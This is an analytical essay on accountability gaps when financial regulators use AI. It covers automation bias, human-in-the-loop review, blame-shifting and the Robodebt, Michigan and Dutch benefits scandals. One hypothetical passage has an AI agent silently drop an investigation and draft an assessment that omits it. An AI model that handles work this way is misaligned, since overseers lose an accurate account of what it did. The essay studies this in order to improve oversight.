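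In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes the more radical argument that machines which keep learning in use break the normal arrangement for assigning responsibility. He argues that people can fairly bear responsibility for a machine only if they have enough control over it. Normally, the operating manual transfers that control from the manufacturer to the user. A user who follows the manual accepts responsibility for what the machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.

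One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's owner had no control over those settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

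How far this applies to a regulator depends on the kind of AI system, which discussions of "AI in government" often leave vague. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on the subject and found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the research but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. They propose five types of system, each with different consequences for responsibility.

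| Type | How it works | Example | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's system for deciding who qualifies for benefits | Errors are traceable to a rule, but discretion moves from caseworkers into software |
| Glass-box | The system learns rules from data, and experts can read them | A county's risk score for child abuse and neglect | Blurs between the data, the designer and the user |
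| Black-box | The system learns rules that even experts cannot meaningfully read | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening CVs | The path to a result is hard to reconstruct |
| General-purpose | An outside company usually trains a model that can do many tasks | New York City's chatbot for business owners | Supplier, platform and agency each control only a part |
| Agentic | The system takes a series of actions over time | Estonia's planned assistant for public services | Moves from single decisions to a continuing process |

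Matthias's lift keeps learning while people ride in it. A document tool normally stays the same between updates, so a regulator can test it before anyone relies on it. Even after testing, the regulator cannot predict every output. One language model gave Fastabend five different answers to the same question about company revenue. No one at the ECB could have known that Heimdall would miss this particular annex.

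Responsibility might still lie with whoever chose to use the system. Thompson holds that even when executives could not have foreseen a particular mistake, ignorance does not excuse them if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Any manager who approves a highlighting tool should know that it will miss passages. The ECB requires a risk assessment before staff build even a prototype, so there should be someone who accepted that risk. The manager might say that the volume of files left no choice, but Thompson would ask what choices remained. The ECB could have used Heimdall and also had staff read a sample of questionnaires in full.

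Matthias anticipates part of this. In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. In another, he dismisses the idea of having an expert verify every result, because nobody would need the machine if enough experts were available. A regulator that adopts AI because it is short of staff is in a similar position.

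For tools like Heimdall, Thompson's reply seems stronger. On his view, the manager can fairly be blamed, because choosing a tool with a known kind of error is an ordinary management decision. His reply is less helpful with explanation, which accountability in Bovens's sense also requires. The manager can justify using Heimdall in general but may be unable to say why it passed over this annex. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* still treats the existence of the gap as an open question.

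### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The ECB would probably look beyond the manager who approved Heimdall and ask who read the file. This might lead to a junior supervisor who had no say over the tool or the deadline. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible for a failure when that person had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

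Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble but kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* front page read, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic causes, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

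Elish argues that the focus on the operators drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

The case against the junior supervisor would look strong, because the annex was in the file and the ECB has said publicly that supervisors make the assessment. But the ECB also presents Heimdall as a way to let supervisors "focus on complex cases". This implies spending less time on simple ones, and with the annex unmarked this candidate looked simple. The supervisor would have used the tool as intended. They might also have accepted its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, but an employer that introduces such a tool can expect some of this.

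Rules that require human review can make this worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that they shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to the people who operate the system. It cites Austria's public employment service, which praised an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When the public grew concerned, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. The ECB likewise argues that its tools improve quality and that humans still decide. Both claims can be true, and nothing suggests that the ECB has treated a supervisor unfairly over Heimdall. Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, so the crumple zone is a plausible prediction for regulators.

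### Officials' interest in avoiding blame

So far, nobody in the vetting case has tried to hide anything. Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2010) argues that the wish to avoid blame has a lasting influence on how public bodies work. Boerbaitz's review of the book summarises Hood's three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. Officials can influence how events look, by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can distribute formal responsibility so that blame falls on another unit or person. Or they can change how they work, for example by following strict protocols that leave little room for personal judgement.

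AI could help with all of these. After the newspaper story, a press office could describe Heimdall as a minor aid. Long before the story, a manager could have made a central technology team responsible for the tool and supervisors responsible for its use, so that each could blame the other. Ordinary staff may be most tempted by the protocol. A supervisor who follows the highlights and misses something has done what colleagues would have done, but one who ignores them, spends two days on the full questionnaire and finds nothing has to explain the delay. Over time this could discourage the independent reading that the ECB is counting on, even if every supervisor doubts the tool.

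*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) applies this theory to automation and suggests that the wish to avoid blame can be decisive when people choose whether to delegate a task to a machine. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes "moral outsourcing", in which developers and institutions deflect blame onto AI by speaking of it as if it had acted by itself. Researchers have tested in experiments whether the public accepts this.

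Boerbaitz criticises Hood on the grounds that motives are hard to prove. A reorganisation that shields a director from blame may also make the agency work better, and an outsider can rarely tell which was the purpose. Under the ECB's delegation rules, for example, managers may not decide sensitive cases, and the definition of sensitivity includes the chance that a decision "may attract negative media or public attention". The rule is consistent with either purpose, because sending such cases upwards puts the most senior people on record instead of leaving a junior supervisor to take the blame, but also gives the cases to committees, where no individual member has to answer alone.

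Hood also argues that blaming can help to pin down responsibility, according to Princeton University Press's page for *The Blame Game*. If the ECB and its software supplier argued in public about who had left annexes out of the specification, outsiders would learn more about Heimdall than they can today.

### Agents and the missing moment of decision

In all these versions of the case, two managers still approve the candidate. An AI agent would make their approval less important. Suppose an agent prepared the file in place of Heimdall. It reads the annex, searches press databases for the foreign investigation and asks the bank for an explanation. The bank sends a reassuring reply, so the agent drops the matter and drafts an assessment that does not mention it. A supervisor approves the draft, and the two managers sign.

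By dropping the investigation, the agent in effect judged that the investigation did not affect the candidate's reputation. That assessment determines whether managers may decide the case at all, yet no official made it. The supervisor did not know about it, and the engineers who had set up the agent knew nothing about the candidate.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents shift responsibility "away from discrete moments of decision toward ongoing processes". A reviewer can ask whether one output of an ordinary classifier was correct. For an agent, it is more useful to ask whether the limits on its actions were suitable and whether anyone could have stepped in while it ran. Courts and review panels mostly examine decisions, so they may be reviewing the wrong thing.

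A well-designed agent can log every search and message, which is more than most supervisors write down. An investigator could use the log to find the exact step at which the agent dropped the matter. But no person took that step, so no one can defend it as their own decision. The person closest to being responsible is whoever allowed the agent to end a line of inquiry without asking.

Requiring approval for an agent's actions, as the Mills review recommends for the FCA, would only partly help. A supervisor would have seen the message to the bank before it went out, but might not have been asked for approval before the agent dropped a question, since that is not obviously an action. The FCA's proposed "first responder" would raise the same problem if it could close alerts about market abuse by itself.

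All of this is prediction. Rystrøm and colleagues describe agentic systems in government as still in their infancy, and Fernández and colleagues found some financial supervisors using agents, but mostly for low-risk internal work.

### Firms that nobody examines

An AI tool can hide a decision even if it only ranks firms and does not act on its own. In a hypothetical example, a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 20 of which have serious problems. It has enough staff to examine 100, so it uses an AI tool to choose them. The 100 it selects include 15 of the 20 with serious problems.

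| | Serious problems | No serious problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This is a good tool, since choosing 100 firms at random would catch only two of the 20 on average. The 85 firms flagged by mistake at least deal with a supervisor who can explain why the examination ended.

Nobody made or signed a decision about the five missed firms, so there is nothing to appeal. Their customers could lose money but do not know there is anything to challenge. If one of the five collapses, the head of the regulator can truthfully say that the tool ranked it 240th and that staff examined the first 100.

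Regulators passed over troubled firms long before they had AI, usually without a written decision. But the supervisor responsible for a firm could at least explain why it had seemed safe. If an AI ranking replaces that supervisor's judgement, the regulator may have only a score to offer as an explanation.

Thompson counts "nondecisions" among the causes of government failures, and his advice to describe the outcome narrowly also applies here. The firm ranked 240th went unexamined because someone decided to examine only 100 of the 1,000 firms, even though no one decided to ignore that firm in particular. Examining only 100 was a choice about how many misses the regulator would tolerate, and a named official could sign for it.

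To estimate how many firms the tool misses, the official would need staff to examine some that it did not flag. If they examined a random 90 of the 900, and examinations never overlooked a serious problem, they would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. This would nearly double their work. Examining a new random sample each year would raise the chance to about 79% over three years, if the tool kept missing five firms a year.

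## Why human review often fails as a check

Regulators that use AI nearly always promise that a person decides, as the ECB does for Heimdall and the FDA does for Elsa. Requiring a person to review or approve AI output before it takes effect is known as having a human in the loop. Machado asks for slightly more when an output materially affects a bank, wanting human understanding and judgement to be central to it, "and not merely 'in the loop'".

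A regulator that promises a human will check the AI's work can easily ensure that a person signs off. But the promise also implies that this person will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this with doctors, caseworkers and civil servants, but hardly ever with supervisors. The results vary so much that outsiders learn very little from the promise unless the regulator also knows how many errors its reviewers catch.

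### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though better evidence is available. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not point it out, as happened with the unhighlighted annex in the vetting example. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) traced omissions mainly to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to people neglecting other information and believing that the machine had better judgement.

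People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to earlier studies summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Both are common in supervision. The studies also found that having to answer to other people for the result reduces over-reliance, so making an official answerable may improve the review as well as give a court or parliament somebody to question later.

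The best-known test on public officials found less automation bias than many people expected. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided whether a school should keep a teacher, based on a score predicting the teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the score more often.

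| Experiment | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | Not found | Found, for algorithmic and human advice alike |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing views and discounting advice that does not. In the second experiment, participants followed a low score more readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination,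 in which case that alertness might fade.

The finding on automation bias is narrow because the experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. People who defer too much to both would show no bias in that comparison, yet a supervisor who accepts a wrong summary does the same damage whether a model or a colleague wrote it. Selective adherence worries me more because of how it works than because of its measured size. For example, a supervisor who already doubts a candidate during vetting may accept an unfavourable AI summary at once and check only a favourable one.

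There is also good evidence that reviewers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a US child-abuse hotline where staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not fit what they knew.

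### Reviewing what a language model wrote

A caseworker can compare a risk score with the rest of the file, but a language model's summary often replaces the rest of the file and reads well even when it is wrong.

One of the more direct tests of human review involved doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the group with error-free advice. The gap was presumably larger on those three cases, because the averages include the three where both groups had sound advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how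 to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, and the faulty advice was wrong far more often than a regulator would tolerate, but the results make it hard to regard a training course as a sufficient safeguard.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Labelling data is much simpler than supervising a bank, but the same incentive applies. If rejecting an AI summary means writing a new one before the end of the day, a supervisor has a reason to judge the original acceptable.

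*Fault Lines* draws on interviews with 17 UK policymakers, practitioners and specialists, held between June and August 2025 and mainly about local government and services for children with special educational needs. Participants described colleagues who relied too heavily on AI output. They also reported that staff used ChatGPT "secretly" with sensitive case notes, that they had little formal training, and that policies were hard to find or understand.

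The case for human review in these interviews includes a social worker who caught a mistake in Copilot's summary of an assessment. The participant who described this said that "the right care plan might not have been provided" if she had not read it. This is a second-hand account of one success, and nobody knows how many similar mistakes got through. According to the interviewees, councils rarely discuss error rates or near misses when they assess their AI tools. A social worker may also know the person being assessed, whereas a supervisor reading about an unfamiliar bank is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

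### Errors that leave with a signature

Suppose a regulator produces 2,000 AI summaries a year and 4% of them, or 80, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch and correct half of these, the other 40 go into files with an official's signature, and anyone who opens one of those files later will see that a person checked the summary.

The number of errors reviewers miss depends heavily on how long they spend on each file. In the table, they catch 15% of errors in three minutes, 50% in ten minutes and 90% in an hour. These rates are invented, but diminishing returns of this sort seem likely.

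| Minutes per file | Hours a year | Errors caught | Errors signed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 68 |
| 10 | 333 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 64 | 16 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 72 | 8 |

Lengthening reviews from three minutes to ten takes about eight hours of work for each extra error caught, and lengthening them from half an hour to an hour takes 125 hours. A regulator that introduced the tool to save time will feel pressure to keep reviews short, near the top of the table, where the saving it reports will look best.

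It could instead spend an hour on each of the 200 most important files and three minutes on each of the rest. This would take 290 hours, slightly less than giving every file ten minutes. If errors are spread evenly, about 62 would be missed instead of 40, but only about one of them would be in an important file. That may well be the better choice, but somebody should make it deliberately, because it means accepting that most files will be signed off after only three minutes of review.

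Reviewers have even less time for each decision when they oversee AI agents. An official who approves 300 agent actions in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, if they take no breaks.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading summaries is a different task, but a supervisor who finds 96 of every 100 summaries correct also learns to expect no errors.

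Better AI may therefore make reviewers worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Better AI can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If a new model cuts the error rate in the example from 4% to 1%, only 20 summaries are wrong, and even reviewers who catch just two of them let 18 through instead of 40. But the human check would then contribute almost nothing, and the regulator should stop citing it as the main safeguard.

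### Loss of skill

Reviewers can only catch errors they know how to recognise. Machado warns of "deskilling", in which people routinely accept AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. The ECB's response includes targeted training, safe places for teams to experiment, and a culture of "respectful mutual challenge". Machado gives no measurements of the problem or the remedies.

Medicine has produced some evidence that using AI may weaken people's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else,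 such as a change in workload or in the patients, may explain part of the fall. It covered only a few months before and after the AI was introduced.

Supervisors might lose skill more slowly, since reading a bank's accounts is less of a reflex than spotting a growth on a screen. The bigger risk is probably to new staff. Junior supervisors learn what an evasive answer looks like by reading hundreds of questionnaires in full. If Heimdall marks the relevant passages from their first day, they may never acquire the judgement that the ECB expects them to apply. A before-and-after comparison would not detect this, because it only measures the loss of skills that people already had.

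### When AI reviews what AI wrote

Reviewers have even less to go on when a bank has used AI to write the document that the regulator's AI summarises. Machado's worry about AI assessing AI is partly about evidence. An experienced supervisor can infer from a clumsy or evasive passage that a bank's managers do not understand their own risks. The bank's model will smooth that passage out, and the regulator's model will then condense it.

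Two models may also share blind spots. Suppose the bank's tool and the regulator's tool each miss 10% of the problems in a loan book. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of the problems. If the regulator's tool misses half of what the bank's tool missed, that figure rises to 5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found considerable overlap in their errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the regulator's model from a different supplier would therefore help less than one might hope. The ECB's practice of sampling raw data looks more useful because it does not depend on either model's text.

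### Review as a licence to use flawed tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from its advice, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green finds that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

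Legislators treat human oversight as what makes a government algorithm acceptable. An agency can therefore adopt a tool that would otherwise face serious objections by adding a person to review its output. This does harm if the reviewer cannot catch the tool's errors, because the policy has reduced scrutiny of the tool without correcting its faults.

In the example of the 2,000 summaries, a board might refuse to approve a tool that gets 80 files a year badly wrong. The same board might approve it if told that an official reviews every summary, without asking how many of the 80 the official will find.

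Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Public review would be difficult for much supervisory work because the files are confidential, though a regulator could publish test results without the files.

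The hotline study is the best evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Green, because staff there caught some of the machine's errors. It does not undermine the proposal, because it suggests that oversight works in some settings, which is a reason to make an agency show that its own is one of them.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

By 2026, some senior financial officials had begun to publicly doubt human review as a check on AI. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

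The Bank's Sarah Breeden made a similar point in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. She was talking about agents that trade and make payments, not about tools that supervisors use.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports on three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants noted that AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They may be right, but firms would also save money if they no longer had to pay people to approve each action.

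A June 2026 FSB consultation on how financial institutions use AI lists "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight. It still presents human approval of every decision as one option, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. Other options include having people step in only when the system's confidence is low, having people set its limits, and providing a switch to stop it. The FSB had published a final report by mid-October, according to the Bank of Japan (2026).

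Others still defend keeping a human in the loop. In *AI assistants for human overseers?*, Bowie (2026) reported in October that speakers at a Bloomberg event had stressed its importance, though Bowie wondered how long the practice would last. Some public servants interviewed for *Fault Lines* were firmer, and one said that AI should not currently be used for decisions that affect people's benefits payments or claims.

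Much of the disagreement over whether human review is realistic stems from differences in volume. Nobody can approve each order in a market that moves in milliseconds. But the ECB handles only about seven vetting procedures per working day across the euro area, and a candidate can wait a few days for an answer. The argument that human review is unrealistic is therefore weak for the ECB's vetting, but stronger for the FCA's monitoring of wholesale markets.

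A bank described in the FSB's consultation uses an AI agent to combat card fraud. The agent monitors for new scams around the clock and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect, so they review a manageable number of rules instead of millions of payments. A regulator could use the same approach for market abuse alerts, with supervisors approving the criteria for closing an alert and checking a sample of those the agent closes.

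"Overall accountability" would still leave the affected firm or person without an explanation. A senior official can answer for the choice of a tool, its limits and its error rate, but a rejected candidate cannot learn from an error rate why the regulator rejected them. For decisions against an identifiable person or firm, somebody who has read the evidence still needs to be able to explain the result.

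### What effective review requires

The FSB's consultation calls human oversight meaningful when the people involved have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The consultation covers banks and insurers, but a regulator would find it awkward to hold itself to a lower standard than the firms it supervises.

Time is the first condition because the others depend on it. A regulator can divide its reviewers' available hours by the number of files to work out how long they have for each one. If they have only three minutes per file, it should either review fewer files properly or stop describing the process as a full review. It also needs to stop rewarding reviewers mainly for speed. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

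Reviewers need to know both the subject and how the tool tends to fail, but this competence is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan knew medicine and had studied AI, and wrong advice still misled them. To stay competent, supervisors probably need to assess some files from start to finish without AI. This also takes time, but it gives the regulator unaided assessments to compare with the tool's.

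Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the tool they are checking. The hotline staff had the caller's account, and a supervisor would need the original questionnaire or the bank's raw data. Ideally, the supervisor would also form a view before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people think first, such as by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced over-reliance more than showing them explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) found that a small obstacle, such as an extra button to click before seeing the model's answer, made people consult the model less. It also changed their behaviour on topics without the obstacle, so a regulator would need to test such a design before relying on it.

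A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Participants in *Fault Lines* described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the power or ability to act. For example, a junior supervisor may have to sign a summary but be unable to delay the case. Rejecting an output should be at least as easy as accepting it. Given what *Bias in the Loop* found about reviewers who had to make their own corrections, someone else should repair the rejected output.

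Finally, the regulator has to measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. The FSB recommends tracking how often people override the AI, but the regulator can't work out that share from the override rate alone. In the example, reviewers corrected 40 of 2,000 summaries, an override rate of 2%. The rate would have been the same if the tool had made only 40 errors and they had caught every one.

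A regulator can tell these situations apart by planting errors. It might add 50 summaries with known mistakes to the normal workload, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before anyone relies on them. Some of the planted mistakes should be omissions, such as a missing reference to an old investigation, since those are the hardest to notice. If reviewers found 25 of the 50, the regulator could be fairly confident that their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind was between about 36% and 64%. Although that range is wide, the regulator would learn much more from it than from a reviewer's signature.

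## Who answered when public decisions failed

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each used software to look for people who had wrongly claimed public benefits. Each pursued tens of thousands of people who owed little or nothing, and courts and investigators spent years establishing who was responsible. These systems used simple rules or older statistical models, not language models or AI agents, and none of them supervised firms. In supervision, human supervisors misjudged Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023. That well-documented failure is a useful baseline for judging how much accountability a regulator could lose by using AI.

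### What the systems did

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on a calculation called income averaging. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If the estimate was higher than the reported figure, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

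Averaging goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a student lives on benefits for half the year, correctly reports no income, and then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An expert witness to the later inquiry points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students and people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings all year.

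Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. Some counts of victims exceed 500,000, probably because they include everyone who received a debt notice.

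Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud determinations with a system called MiDAS. The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so some people had to defend answers they had given on a form in 2007. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state seized wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations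 of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

Of the three systems, the Dutch one is closest to the tools that rank firms for supervisors. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who checked a high-scoring application received no information about why it had scored high.

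Officials used the Dutch model only to choose whom to check, and much of the harm came from what they did next. They applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its benefit for the entire year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Investigators suspected other families because they distrusted the families' childcare agency, and this did not require an algorithm.

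### Who noticed and who could have stopped them

Robodebt continued even though members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected its income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal that cancels one person's debt does not oblige the department to stop using the same method on everybody else. Officials also ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, as witnesses later told the royal commission.

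The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an investigation in 2017. The investigation could have ended the scheme two years earlier, but a senior official misled the Ombudsman. In 2018 the head of the Department of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful. The government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

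Michigan later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The accused knew the conclusions about them were wrong, but they had to persuade the agency one case at a time. A car workers' union, a legal centre and several of the accused sued, and the state settled in 2017.

The Dutch authorities had warnings too. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. Parents could appeal to the courts, but this did little for them because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the tax authority's reading of the law and upheld the strict repayment rule.

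### What happened to the officials

Australia has gone furthest in naming individuals. In August 2022 it set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses. Its budget was about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's bank and insurance supervisor. The inquiry's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A sealed section of the report referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

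A separate taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Her breaches included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice about the robodebt scheme.

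The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided not to investigate, then changed its mind, and its inquiry began only in April 2025. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the commission concluded in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not find corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015. Campbell had been found to have breached the code 12 times, but the two bodies applied different tests.

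The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions and statements were not admissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption commission can compel people to answer questions they could otherwise refuse, and in return prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. The article adds that it is unclear what the two will suffer beyond damage to their reputations. Australians got a fuller explanation partly by giving up the heaviest possible consequence, criminal punishment. Investigators of a serious failure of a regulator's AI might face the same choice, and would probably want the explanation more, since so few people would understand what the system had done.

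According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, the commission attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, and he responded that ministers must be able to rely on the advice they receive. An official who signs a decision based on an AI summary could make much the same defence. In Morrison's case, though, the commission could look beyond the minister and find someone who had meant to mislead, and both of its corruption findings depended on that intention. If a language model left the same legal doubt out of a briefing, the minister would be just as badly informed, but investigators would find no one who had intended it. They could still look for carelessness, for example by whoever approved the tool without testing it for omissions, but that is a much weaker charge than corruption.

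The Dutch response was more dramatic but focused less on individuals. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and a month later the whole government resigned. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the next election, and he led the new government too. Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs, resigned as leader of the Labour Party. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state has immunity. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another. When a whole government resigns, voters see that something serious has happened, but they learn little about who chose the model's inputs or ignored Palmen's memo.

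In Michigan, claimants sued the agency and eventually won compensation, which the state paid. In the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the agency's director, Julia Dale, welcomed the outcome of a lawsuit that had pointed out "the limitations of our existing computer system". The system did have limitations, but they do not explain why officials decided to let it find people guilty of fraud without a check and impose large penalties automatically.

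### What the victims received

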